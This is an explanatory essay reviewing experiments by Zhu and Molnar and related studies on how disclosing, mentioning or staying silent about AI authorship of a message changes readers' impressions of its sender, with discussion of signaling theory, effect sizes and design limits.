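# Whether being told that AI may have written a message changes trust in its sender

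## What readers infer from a message, and what AI changes

People judge one another partly by what they write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have complicated this, because a person can now send a fluent, personal message without writing any of it.

Suppose Alex breaks a leg playing sports, and a close friend drives Alex to the hospital, then visits almost every day for a month, bringing food and helping with work. Alex later sends the friend a 230-word thank-you email, recalling the rush to the hospital and the meals, calling the friend "my rock", and promising to do the same if the need ever arises. The email gives the friend evidence that Alex noticed all that help, spent some time looking for the right words, and meant them, though the friend learns almost nothing new about the past month.

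ChatGPT drafted the email, and Zhu and Molnar (2025) had people read it and rate its sender in a University of Michigan experiment reported in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*. Anyone in Alex's position could get something similar in seconds by typing a line about the leg and the meals. If Alex did that, the friend would be wrong about the time and thought behind the email but might still be right about the feeling, since plenty of grateful people write badly and know it. A reader's judgment of the person behind a message, as sincere or lazy or trustworthy, is the *sender impression*. The question is what happens to this impression when the reader hears that AI wrote the message, or might have, and what happens when nobody mentions AI.

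### Why effort counts as evidence

Signaling theory in economics explains when an observer can learn something about a person from what that person does. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be and has to judge by visible characteristics. Spence calls the ones an applicant can choose to change, such as education, signals. A signal separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if the more productive applicants can acquire it more easily.

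Spence's own example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. A given amount of education, *y*, costs the weaker group *y* and the stronger group only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A weaker applicant would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, and doesn't bother. A stronger applicant spends 0.75 to gain the same 1, and does. The employer's guess about who is who turns out to be correct, and it would for any threshold between 1 and 2. Now let education cost nothing for either group. Everyone acquires it, and the employer is back to guessing. (If the cost had merely fallen, the employer could have raised the bar. At zero no bar helps.)

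Spence counted time and psychological strain among the costs of a signal, so his theory applies to letters as well as diplomas. People often shorten it to the rule that a signal is credible when it is hard to fake, which is fair if "hard" means harder for those who lack the quality than for those who have it. An hour spent on a handwritten apology is less of a burden to someone who is sorry and would have brooded about the matter anyway. A job applicant who understands the post can quickly write three specific sentences about it, while someone applying to two hundred posts can't. A friend who paid attention to the meals can easily mention them.

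Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, use the term "mental proof" for an observable action that certifies something unobservable in a person's mind, such as an intention or a value. People rely on mental proofs where honesty is hard to enforce, as in hiring and dating. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that AI can undermine these proofs by making it easier to decide what to say.

### What a text generator does to the signal

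There is good evidence that writing worked as a signal in at least one market, and that it then largely stopped working. On Freelancer.com, employers post small one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, scored how closely proposals for coding jobs engaged with the job. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250, a score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance of a proposal from the average) raised a freelancer's chances as much as a $26 price cut did. Employers had reason to value better-tailored proposals, because they came from freelancers who had put in more time, and that effort predicted who would complete the job.

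After chatbots spread, employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a freelancer would finish the work. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took more effort tended to be less tailored.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the AI cover-letter tool in April 2023. One click produced a letter matched to the job post, and freelancers sent over three quarters of these letters within a minute of clicking. Employers could not see who had used the tool. Letters became more tailored, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks, meaning that the employer opened a private chat, fell by 52%. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and also by about 36% for letters from freelancers who didn't use it. The difference suggests that some employers could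 tell the two apart. Some freelancers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, so the 36% is not a clean measure of what unaided writers lost. Still, it is roughly what one would expect from Spence's argument, because an employer who can't reliably distinguish two kinds of letter will discount both.

AI reduces the effort of writing a message, and it also makes it hard to check who wrote it. Unlike a plagiarized thank-you note, a generated one has no original that somebody could find. Zhu and Molnar cite studies from 2021 to 2024 in which readers mostly failed to tell AI text from human text, and research showing that detection software is weak, particularly on passages that a person and a program have both worked on. Even if the software were reliable, few people would use it to check a friend's condolences.

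### Trust in whom, or in what

"Trust" in a message can mean trust in the sender's character, in the quality of the text, or in the truth of its content, and a reader can easily have one without the others. Another of Zhu and Molnar's test emails is from a nanny applicant who mentions years of experience with children of all ages. A parent might think the letter well written and believe every word about the experience, but still think less of the applicant for having a chatbot write the introduction. Or the parent might warm to the applicant but doubt the experience. The parent could check the claims by calling a former employer, but the call would not show how much care went into the letter.

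In *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?* (Liu, Mittal and colleagues, 2022), one participant judged the emails in the study separately from their sender. The participant would be unhappy to learn that AI had written them, and would think less of the sender, but still said that "all of them were actually good emails".

Researchers' trust scales don't always separate judgments of a sender's character from other expectations. Liu and colleagues showed readers emails written by people, but told them that the emails came from a person, a person with AI help, or an AI system. They then averaged the answers to three questions into a trust score from 1 to 5. For a note to a friend whose pet had died, one question was whether the sender was actually concerned for the friend, which is clearly about character. For a customer's enquiry, one was whether the reader expected the customer to buy the product,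 which is closer to a sales prediction. Scores fell with the AI label in both cases, from 4.59 to 4.18 for the condolence emails and from 3.40 to 3.12 for the enquiries, but only the first drop is much evidence of a change in readers' impressions of the sender.

Zhu and Molnar asked readers only about the sender, on ten traits including sincere, trustworthy, diligent and intelligent. Their results can't show whether readers believed the nanny's account of past jobs. Similarly, an experiment on whether people believe news articles with an AI label can't show what they would think of a friend who used AI to say thank you.

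### What the reader knows about AI use

Readers can also differ in what they have heard about a message's origin. Zhu and Molnar compared four states of knowledge.

| What the reader hears | Name | What Zhu and Molnar told readers about Alex's email |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | No-information condition | Nothing; readers went straight on to judge Alex |
| AI is possible | Highlighting | It could be entirely AI-generated or entirely Alex's own work |
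| AI was used | Disclosure | Alex generated the whole message and changed none of it |
| A person wrote it | Known human authorship | Alex wrote it without AI, "word by word" |

The gap between the last two rows is the *AI penalty*, which is how much worse a reader's impression of the sender is when they believe AI wrote a text than when they believe a human wrote the same text. Most early research measured some version of this gap. Testing whether readers discount a message unprompted requires the first row, and testing the effect of a mere reminder requires the second. Liu and colleagues included a group that saw no label, but they used it to check that the emails seemed human-written.

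The wording in the table describes extremes, but much real use falls between them. On Freelancer.com, about one AI-drafted letter in twenty was sent five minutes or more after the click, long enough for real revision. Senders may be penalized even for partial use. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an AI penalty both for messages written with AI assistance and for messages created entirely by AI.

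The four states describe what a reader has heard, not what the reader believes. Employers on Freelancer.com heard nothing about whether AI was used in any particular letter, but they still grew warier of tailored letters. *Suspicion* is a belief, short of certainty, that AI wrote or helped to write a message. It can arise in any state where the reader lacks a firm answer.

Most real messages belong in the first row. Molnar, in an account of the research for the University of Michigan, likens the group that received no information to everyday life. This is mainly because a sender who expects a penalty for admitting to AI use, and knows the reader probably can't detect it, does best to keep quiet. People seem to understand this. One student interviewed by Liu and colleagues avoided clicking on suggested replies, even good ones, because the recipient would take the reply as a sign of real effort.

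Most people who write a message themselves also say nothing about AI, because it wouldn't occur to them to mention it, and a chatbot user could easily add a line saying "I wrote this without AI". So a reader can't conclude much from the absence of a disclosure. This doesn't establish how often senders disclose AI use, which may well vary between a workplace with a disclosure rule and a group of friends. But as long as disclosure lowers trust, and people know that it does, senders have an incentive to say nothing.

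A reader in the no-information condition may know that chatbots can write thank-you notes, and may even have used one to do so. Whether this knowledge affects the reader's judgment of Alex depends on its *salience*, which is how readily it comes to mind while judging. Low salience is different from a low estimate of the chance that AI was used. One reader may consider whether AI wrote the note and decide that it probably didn't, while another never thinks of the possibility but might call it quite likely if asked. The two could form nearly the same opinion of Alex, but a reminder that AI can write such notes would change the second reader's opinion much more.

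### Reading the ratings

Experiments in this field usually ask for ratings, say from 1 to 7 for how sincere the sender seems. Raw ratings are hard to combine because a thank-you note will naturally score higher on friendliness than a colleague's comments on a marketing proposal, whoever wrote either. Researchers therefore *standardise* ratings by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that 0 is average and +1 is one standard deviation above it. Zhu and Molnar standardised the ratings for each trait within each type of message, then averaged the ten traits into one score.

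Psychologists usually express the size of a difference between two groups as *Cohen's d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that a random reader from the higher-rating group gives a better rating than a random reader from the lower-rating group about 64% of the time.

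A gap in standardised ratings resembles Cohen's d, but it divides the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation across all readers, whereas d uses the standard deviation within each group. Suppose three readers who believe a person wrote the email rate Alex's sincerity 5, 6 and 7, and three who believe AI wrote it give 3, 4 and 5. The averages are 6 and 4, and the standard deviation within each group is 1, so d is 2. The standard deviation across all six readers is about 1.41, because it includes the difference between the groups, so the gap in standardised ratings is only 1.41. Zhu and Molnar's figures show the same discrepancy. Between readers who knew that Alex had written the message and readers who knew that AI had, the gap in average scores was 1.33 and Cohen's d was 1.69.

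## Two experiments comparing silence, a stated possibility and disclosure

Zhu and Molnar first compared the four states of knowledge in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, and released the results as a preprint in January 2025. They ran a second experiment with new messages about seven months after the first, and *Computers in Human Behavior* published both experiments in 2026.

### How the first experiment ran

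Zhu and Molnar recruited 671 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All were in the United States, spoke English as their main language and had a perfect approval record on the site. Twenty-one quit partway and three failed an attention check, leaving 647 people with an average age of 37. The survey was titled "Social Perceptions in Interpersonal Communication", and neither the recruitment nor the instructions mentioned AI, because the experiment needed one group that wasn't already thinking about it.

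Each person read one email from Alex. Some read the thank-you note about the broken leg, and some read the nanny application. Others played a personnel officer at a media company reading a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a marketer who had asked Alex, a junior manager on another team, to comment on a draft proposal and received four numbered suggestions. Alex was a friend or colleague in two of these scenarios and a stranger in the other two. Using different scenarios guards against a result that holds for only one kind of email, since many people might forgive someone for using a chatbot to write a cover letter but not a thank-you note.

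Up to this point, everyone given the same scenario had seen the same thing. The no-information group then judged Alex immediately. The other three groups first read a notice saying that a chatbot is a program that generates human-like text, that people may use one for all kinds of messages, and that the results "can be indistinguishable from human-written text". Zhu and Molnar then told the known-human group that Alex had written every word, and the disclosure group that Alex had used a chatbot for the whole message. They asked the highlighting group to imagine being unsure which was true.

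Everyone then wrote a first impression of Alex, of any length, and rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits: friendly, sincere, polite, authentic, trustworthy, intelligent, skilled, creative, diligent and thoughtful. Questions about AI came at the end, and the no-information group saw the chatbot notice only then.

The ten ratings rose and fell together, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how consistently a set of questions captures the same thing) of 0.97 out of a possible 1. This implies an average correlation of about 0.76 between any two traits. Zhu and Molnar therefore lost little information by averaging the ratings, but because trustworthiness is only one of the ten traits, the average is closer to a measure of general goodwill toward Alex than of trust in particular. The trustworthiness rating very probably moved with the rest, because a reader who decides that Alex is lazy tends to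 rate Alex lower on nearly everything.

### The ratings

| Group | Average sender impression | Positive minus negative words, per 100 words written |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.43 | 11.4 |
| Known human authorship | 0.39 | 11.0 |
| Highlighting | 0.13 | 9.9 |
| Disclosure | −0.94 | 2.9 |

Zero in the middle column is the average rating, which the disclosure group's low ratings lower. The 0.43 therefore does not measure how much participants liked Alex on the original seven-point scale.

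Disclosure made ratings much worse. The difference between the disclosure group and the known-human group (*d* = 1.69) was about twice the usual threshold for a large effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about an 88% chance that a random reader who believed Alex wrote the email would give a better rating than a random reader who believed AI wrote it. Zhu and Molnar had predicted the direction of only this result in their preregistered plan. They registered the other comparisons as open questions and applied a stricter test to them to allow for making several at once.

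The no-information group rated Alex slightly higher than the known-human group did, but the difference was trivial and not statistically significant (*d* = 0.07). A small experiment can miss a real difference, so the confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, is more informative. It ran from the no-information group liking Alex 0.08 less to liking Alex 0.14 more. The full penalty for disclosed AI use was 1.33, so if silence lowered ratings at all, it was probably by no more than about 6% of that amount.

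That bound applies to the average over four emails, and it is much looser for any single one. Zhu and Molnar planned for about 160 readers per group, enough for a roughly 95% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.4. Each scenario within a group had only about 40 readers, enough for the same chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.8. If readers, without being prompted, marked down the cover letter by 0.3 and did not mark down the other three emails, the overall average would fall by less than 0.08, which is inside the interval. Such a discount is plausible for job applications, because employers on Freelancer.com started to discount tailored letters even though nobody had told them which ones came from AI.

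Highlighting lowered the average to 0.13, which was 0.30 below the no-information group (*d* = 0.51) and 0.26 below the known-human group (*d* = 0.43). Both differences were statistically significant. The highlighting group was told that Alex might or might not have used a chatbot, which gave them no information about Alex because it was just as true for the readers who were told nothing.

Zhu and Molnar conclude that only attention can explain the difference, meaning that readers don't consider AI unless they are told it is possible. This is the most natural explanation, but "only" is a little strong, because the notice also contained a fact about chatbots. Somebody who had never realized that a chatbot could write a convincing thank-you note would have learned it from the notice, and could have lowered Alex's ratings for that reason. There were probably few such people in the sample, since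 nearly half had used a chatbot for a message of their own in the previous two weeks.

The highlighting group still thought far better of Alex than the disclosure group did (*d* = 1.28). Its average was about a fifth of the way down from the average for known human authorship to the average for disclosure. Zhu and Molnar convert this fraction into an implied probability of AI use.

### First impressions in the readers' own words

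Rating scales can prompt people to consider qualities they wouldn't have thought of themselves, so the free-text answers are a useful check. Zhu and Molnar scored these answers with a program that looks up each word in a list of positive and negative words, then subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive ones.

Readers in the known-human group used 11.8 positive words and 0.8 negative words per hundred, compared with 6.1 and 3.2 in the disclosure group. One reader in the disclosure group called Alex "lazy and insincere". Another, who had just imagined nursing Alex for a month, said they would have been "very upset and hurt".

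The highlighting group's words scored 9.9 and the no-information group's 11.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhu and Molnar read this as a sign that people's first impressions under uncertainty were even more positive than their ratings.

Highlighting may also have changed first impressions by too little for the word analysis to detect. It moved ratings 22% of the way from the no-information score to the disclosure score, and it moved word scores a similar 18% of the way, but the word scores are a less precise measure. Even the full AI penalty has a *d* of only 0.26 when the unit is a single word, and a fifth of an effect that small is very hard to detect. The program also scores words one at a time, so it will count "not sincere" as praise if "sincere" is on its list. In addition, the statistical test treated thousands of words as separate observations when many came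 from the same person, which makes the averages look more exact than they are. The word scores therefore support the AI penalty, but they are poor evidence that highlighting had no effect on first impressions.

### The second experiment

Zhu and Molnar wanted to know whether people had become warier by mid-2025, after more time to get used to chatbots. They recruited 654 more American adults and replaced the emails with a detailed dating profile, a social media post about a summer internship, and a text apologizing for canceling dinner (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*).

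Changing the format was a sensible test. A 230-word email clearly takes work, and a reader might give its sender credit for that, whereas people write text messages quickly. A dating profile is closer to an advertisement, so readers have reason to expect some embellishment. If readers were wary of AI anywhere in ordinary correspondence, a stranger's dating profile would be a good place to look for that wariness.

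These readers were no warier. Disclosure again lowered their opinions of the sender, and those who heard nothing again judged the sender about as favorably as those who knew that a person had written the text. Zhu and Molnar also asked about the effort behind the message, and readers who heard nothing credited the sender with as much mental effort as readers who knew a person had written it.

Dolan reports that the results of this experiment "fully replicated" those of the first, which should include the drop after a mention of AI. But neither Dolan nor Molnar's own article for the news site The Conversation gives the size of that drop, so the figure of 0.30 for highlighting comes only from the first experiment. Both experiments support the finding that silence and known human authorship had equal effects.

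Summaries of the research tend to blur these two findings. A press release about Zhu and Molnar's work reports that participants in realistic situations treated messages "of unknown origin" as if a human had written them. This is true of readers who were told nothing, but the highlighting group didn't know the origin either and formed worse impressions of Alex. Dolan correctly notes that the highlighting group's impressions were much closer to the known-human group's than to the disclosure group's, but omits that they were worse than the no-information group's. A reader of either account could easily miss that, in the first experiment, uncertainty about AI was harmless to the sender only when nobody pointed it out.

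### Every message came from a chatbot

Zhu and Molnar drafted all four emails with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and edited them lightly to even out their length. They also used generated text in the second experiment. Molnar's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive* shows the apology about dinner as a phone screenshot captioned as AI-generated. So the statement that Alex had written the message "word by word" was false every time, and every reader in the no-information group who believed Alex wrote the email was mistaken.

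The experiments therefore test the effect of a belief about who wrote a message, not whether people can detect AI. Within each scenario, all four groups judged the same words, so any difference between them must come from what they were told afterward. To test detection, Zhu and Molnar would have needed to include emails written by real people and check whether readers who were told nothing rated those higher. The results don't show how such readers would treat a plainer, clumsier note from an actual friend.

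The generated emails were a hard test of the finding about silence, though, because their wording gave readers reasons to suspect AI. In GPT-4o's emails, the nanny applicant opens by hoping that "this message finds you well", the grateful friend compares the reader to "a ray of sunshine", and the colleague wants "nuanced strategies that resonate with distinct consumer groups". Still, readers who were told nothing about who wrote the email rated Alex as highly, on average, as readers who were assured that Alex wrote it.

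The weak point in the comparison is the assurance that Alex didn't use a chatbot. People who had read about the ray of sunshine and then learned that chatbots can imitate people might not quite believe it. If many people in the known-human group had such doubts, their ratings would be lower than those of convinced readers, and the no-information group would be matching a benchmark that was too low. The known-human group's written impressions suggest that such doubts were rare, since fewer than one word in a hundred was negative.

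### When the readers heard about AI

Readers were told how Alex had written the email, or that AI might have been used, only after they finished reading it. Nothing in the survey had prompted them to think about chatbots while they read, so they then had to revise whatever opinion they had formed. People often learn about AI use this way in real life, as when a friend lets slip a week later that ChatGPT helped with a thank-you note. A label at the top of a message is different because the reader can look for signs of AI from the first line.

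It isn't obvious whether a warning before or after the email would hurt Alex more. A reader warned first may notice every stock phrase and judge Alex more harshly. But someone already touched by the email may feel foolish on learning where it came from, and punish Alex for that as well. The figures of 0.30 for highlighting and 1.33 for the full penalty apply when readers get the information after reading the email.

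The known-human group read the same notice about chatbots as the highlighting group, including the warning that generated text can be indistinguishable from human text. They rated Alex about as highly as people who had read no such notice. Mentioning AI evidently doesn't harm a sender if the reader also learns that the sender didn't use it. Alex's ratings were lower when the notice left open who wrote the email.

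This argument has a gap, because the known-human group received two pieces of information that could have had opposite effects. The notice might have made readers warier in general, and the assurance about Alex might have restored exactly as much trust as the notice removed. Another group that read the notice but was told nothing about Alex before giving its ratings would settle the question. If that group rated Alex as highly as the no-information group did, general talk about chatbots would be harmless, and the damage would come from raising the possibility that a particular person had used one. If its ratings were as low as the highlighting group's, a general reminder would be enough to reduce trust.

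### Objections to the design

Because Alex was fictional, the readers had never driven Alex to the hospital and would never leave children in Alex's care. They also earned a dollar whatever they answered. These conditions could distort the results in two ways.

The more serious problem concerns the readers who were told nothing about AI. People generally accept the premises of a made-up scenario, so if a survey presents an email from Alex, they assume Alex wrote it. A participant who thought about authorship might have concluded, correctly, that the researchers had supplied the text. Some readers may therefore have shown no suspicion because the exercise didn't seem to call for any, and they might be less trusting of messages in their own inbox. The employers on Freelancer.com were reading real proposals and spending their own money, and they did become warier. But the highlighting group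 read the same made-up scenario and gave lower ratings when AI was mentioned. The format evidently didn't stop people from holding possible AI use against an imaginary sender, though it may have made them less likely to think of it unaided.

These experiments may also exaggerate the AI penalty, because participants risked nothing by calling an imaginary friend lazy and might be more lenient when something is at stake. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* reports two experiments in which participants played a trust game for real money, where one player decides how far to rely on another. For the most part, those who learned that the other player had written with AI help trusted that player no less and did not punish the player with smaller payments. Ratings of Alex, by contrast, fell sharply (*d* = 1.69). The two results can both be right, since the players had used AI as an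 aid while Alex had used it for everything, and a person can think a stranger lazy and still expect to be paid back. But a large drop on a rating scale may not carry over to how people act.

People also think less of suspected AI users in real conversation, not only when reading a single email from a fictional sender. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) found that when people chatted with each other, those who thought their partner was using more algorithmic replies saw that partner as less cooperative, less friendly and more dominant. The link may partly run the other way, because a cold or pushy partner can seem more like a machine.

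A different objection is that Zhu and Molnar tested only extremes. Their disclosure statement describes a sender who had AI generate the whole message and didn't edit it. Many real senders ask a chatbot for a draft and rewrite half of it, or write the message themselves and ask for corrections. Sahebi and colleagues found a penalty for assisted writing too, so the effect doesn't depend on the extreme case, though its size may. Zhu and Molnar cite a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher on apologies, in which AI did less harm when the sender had used it only to translate or fix grammar. The figure of 1.33 is probably best taken as the penalty for complete delegation, with a smaller penalty in most real cases.

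Partial use complicates the results for highlighting in a less predictable way. Readers had to choose between a fully generated email and a fully human one. If they had been told that Alex might have had some help from a chatbot, they would probably have thought it more likely and minded it less. Those two changes would have opposite effects on their trust in Alex, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger. This objection doesn't apply to the results for the no-information group, because its members were told nothing about how Alex wrote the email.

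They also aren't open to the objection that the wording invited doubt. The highlighting group read an explanation of chatbots, was told that generated text can pass for human, and then had to imagine being uncertain whether Alex had written the email, which ordinary readers are seldom told to do. Some participants probably guessed what the survey was about and gave the skeptical answers they thought were expected. If so, 0.30 overstates the effect a passing mention of AI would have in real life. But the heavy-handed wording also makes it more surprising that readers reacted so mildly. The survey presented the two possibilities as though they were equally plausible, and readers on average still judged Alex much more as they would someone who had written the email than someone who hadn't.

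The messages in both experiments were nearly all warm: thanks, an apology, two eager applications and a dating profile. Even the colleague with four criticisms starts by praising the draft. *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reports on newer University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. A sender who used a chatbot for a complaint or a refusal might therefore be judged less harshly than Alex was for the thank-you note. The lack of suspicion among readers who were told nothing is also more striking, because they were reading the kind of message people seem most likely to doubt.

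## How likely readers think AI use is, once it is mentioned

The highlighting group rated Alex 0.13 on average, between the known-human group's 0.39 and the disclosure group's −0.94. Zhu and Molnar used these three averages, rather than a direct question, to estimate how likely the highlighting group thought it was that Alex had used AI.

### From a rating to a probability

Imagine a reader who would rate Alex's sincerity 6 out of 7 if Alex certainly wrote the email and 3 if a chatbot certainly did. If the reader thinks there is a one in three chance that it was the chatbot, a natural compromise is 5, which is two thirds of 6 plus one third of 3. Zhu and Molnar assume that readers on average compromise in this way:

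impression under uncertainty = *p*(human) × impression if human + *p*(AI) × impression if AI

The two probabilities add up to 1, so *p*(AI) is the only unknown, and rearranging gives

*p*(AI) = (impression if human − impression under uncertainty) ÷ (impression if human − impression if AI)

With the ratings of Alex, this is 0.26 ÷ 1.33, or about 19%. This is the *implied probability* of AI use. Zhu and Molnar give it as 19.4% and conclude that readers thought Alex about four times as likely to have written the email as to have generated it. (Their preprint puts the chance of human authorship at 79.6%, a slip for 80.6%.)

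The estimate is rough. The confidence interval for the gap of 0.26 ran from 0.13 to 0.39, so even if the full penalty of 1.33 is exactly right, the implied probability could be anywhere from about 10% to 29%. The separate figures for the four emails are rougher still: 14.3% for the cover letter, 18.4% for the thank-you note, 20.2% for the colleague's feedback and 23.8% for the nanny application. Each comes from about a quarter of the readers and has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points either way, so their order may be due to chance.

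The same calculation on readers' written first impressions gives 13.6%. The highlighting group's word choices didn't differ significantly from the known-human group's, so the true figure could as easily be zero as 19%.

The formula gives −3% for the no-information group, which in practice means zero, since a probability can't be negative. The possibility of AI use therefore had practically no effect on these readers' ratings. They may never have thought of it, so they might well have given a higher figure if asked how likely AI use was.

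### From a probability to a rating

The formula also works in reverse, predicting readers' rating of Alex from any given chance of AI use. The predicted rating is 0.39 minus 1.33 times that chance.

| Chance of AI use | Where the figure comes from | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Share of days on which participants used AI for a message | 0.18 |
| 19.4% | Implied by the highlighting group's ratings | 0.13 |
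| 31.6% | Participants' estimate of how many Americans use AI for messages weekly | −0.03 |
| 46% | Share of participants who used AI for a message in the past two weeks | −0.22 |
| 50% | A reader who takes the two possibilities as equally likely | −0.28 |

After rating Alex, participants guessed that 31.6% of Americans used AI for messages weekly. The highlighting group rated Alex higher than the roughly −0.03 expected if they had assumed a 31.6% chance that Alex had used AI. But half of them were imagining a friend or a colleague, and participants guessed that only 24.8% of the people close to them used AI for messages weekly. That figure predicts a rating of 0.06 and falls inside the 10% to 29% range. So readers treated Alex better than their beliefs about other people would suggest, though perhaps only slightly.

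### Were the readers too generous?

Zhu and Molnar call the highlighting group's impressions "overly positive". A chatbot had written every email, so in one sense the impressions were too positive, but the readers had no way of knowing that. The relevant question is whether 19% was too low given what they could know.

Zhu and Molnar point out that 46% of their participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. If 46% were the right estimate for Alex's email, readers should have rated Alex at −0.22, and a rating of 0.13 would be very generous. But the 46% counts people who used AI at least once, and readers were judging a single message. If 100 people each send 50 messages in two weeks, and 46 of them use a chatbot for one message each, fewer than 1% of the messages involve AI even though 46% of the people have used it.

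How often people used AI is a better guide. Participants reported using it for messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or about 16% of days. This probably overstates the share of messages involving AI, because people who use a chatbot for one email will usually write others that day without it. The 16% also includes light editing, whereas the highlighting group had to choose between an email that was entirely generated and one that was entirely Alex's. An implied probability of 19% is already above 16%, so it isn't generous.

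Estimates for other kinds of writing are similar. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) analyzes text from several public sources up to September 2024, two months before Zhu and Molnar's first experiment. By then, AI had helped write roughly 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job postings. These documents are mostly formal, so they are only a loose guide to personal email, but all the figures are well below 46%.

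A good objection is that Alex's email was not a typical message. People are more likely to want help with 230 words of thanks or a job application than with a note saying that the train is late, so AI use is probably more common among such emails than among messages in general. The style is also evidence. Suppose an email as long and polished as Alex's is three times as common among AI-written messages as among human-written ones. If 16 of every 100 messages involve AI and 84 don't, counting each of the 16 three times raises the chance that AI wrote this one to 48 in 132, or 36%. The formula then predicts a rating of −0.09. A reader who starts at 16% should end up at 19% only if the email's length and polish are almost no evidence of AI.

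Clear, informative writing is probably some evidence of AI use. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote short paragraphs of political opinion and then edited AI versions until these matched their views. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. AI helped weak writers most, which made the paragraphs more alike.

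A careful reader could therefore treat unusual polish as a reason for suspicion. Readers don't seem to do this without prompting, since in a further experiment by Röttger and colleagues they trusted the AI-assisted writers more. That experiment used political paragraphs, and the result may not apply to personal messages such as thank-you notes, because a friend's sudden eloquence might be more noticeable than a stranger's. Still, most readers probably count good writing in the writer's favor.

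"Overly positive" is a fair description of the readers who heard nothing about AI, because it is hard to defend ignoring the possibility of AI use in a long, polished email. Whether it also fits the highlighting group depends on how much a sensible reader should infer from the style, which the 46% figure doesn't show.

### Suspicion and leniency

The argument so far assumes that readers put the chance of AI use at 19%. That is correct only if they averaged the two possibilities, and Zhu and Molnar themselves raise a reason to doubt that they did.

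Error management theory, from evolutionary psychology, concerns decisions in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other. It makes sense to build smoke alarms that go off too easily, for example, because a false alarm is annoying but a missed fire can be fatal. A reader of Alex's email could mistakenly accept a generated message as genuine, or think badly of a friend who really did write it. If the false accusation seems worse, the reader may give Alex the benefit of the doubt. Someone who thinks a false accusation is four times as bad as being fooled, and who has to decide one way or the other, should accept the email as genuine unless the chance of AI use is above 80%. Such a reader could believe that Alex probably used a chatbot and still rate Alex as if the email were genuine.

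This could explain why the implied probability is so low, but it doesn't fit the experiment especially well. Nobody accuses anybody by clicking a number in an anonymous survey, and Alex didn't exist. The theory also suggests that people should be more lenient with friends and colleagues than with strangers, since wrongly doubting a friend costs more. Yet the implied probabilities for the friend and the colleague average 19.3%, and those for the two job applicants average 19.1%. (With so few readers per email, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.)

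The spread of the ratings counts against a strict threshold. If readers had made an all-or-nothing decision, about a fifth of the highlighting group would have judged Alex as harshly as the disclosure group did and the rest as kindly as the known-human group did, giving a standard deviation of about 0.83. The standard deviation implied by Zhu and Molnar's statistics is only about 0.67, which fits better with most readers marking Alex down slightly. Milder leniency could still have raised everyone's ratings.

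In an earlier experiment on which Molnar also worked, people who considered an uncertain possibility were sometimes harsher than averaging predicts. *Seen and not seen* (2023) asked 936 people to judge strangers who went to places such as gyms and bars during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants who weren't prompted to think about vaccination judged them about as favorably as strangers they knew to be fully vaccinated. This closely resembles the result for readers who heard nothing about AI. Participants who were prompted to think about vaccination were more critical, sometimes more than the chance of vaccination justified.

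This result is consistent with error management theory, because trusting an unvaccinated stranger might make someone ill, while silently disapproving of a vaccinated one carries no risk. But the result also means we can't assume that readers are lenient whenever they are unsure. If Alex's readers overreacted to the reminder as some of those participants did, they thought the chance of AI use was even lower than 19%.

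Averaging can also fail for reasons unrelated to leniency. When people think a bird is probably a heron but possibly a crane, they often predict its behavior as if it were certainly a heron, because it is hard to keep both possibilities in mind. A reader who thinks there is a 35% chance that Alex used AI may likewise assume that Alex didn't and mostly ignore the other possibility. Hurt feelings may not be proportional to probability either. Learning for certain that a friend had AI write a thank-you note could hurt far more than five times as much as thinking there is a one in five chance of it.

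Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, found evidence that people make poor use of their expectations when deciding whom to trust. They studied decisions in which trusting another person benefits someone only if that person reciprocates. Expectations of reciprocity influenced people more when the experimenters made them accessible or supplied them as objective probabilities, and precise probabilities had stronger effects than ambiguous ones. Zhu and Molnar's highlighting group was only told to imagine being uncertain. Its members may have estimated the chance of AI use reasonably well but made little use of that estimate.

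### Asking readers what they believe

The obvious remedy is to ask each reader in the highlighting group, after they rate Alex, how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that a chatbot wrote this particular email. If the answers averaged about 19%, the ratings would match what readers believed. If they averaged 40%, the formula would predict a rating of −0.14, and the actual 0.13 would mean that readers had penalized Alex much less than the formula predicts for that level of suspicion. Paying readers for accurate guesses would help, since people who are reluctant to think badly of Alex may also be reluctant to say that Alex probably used AI.

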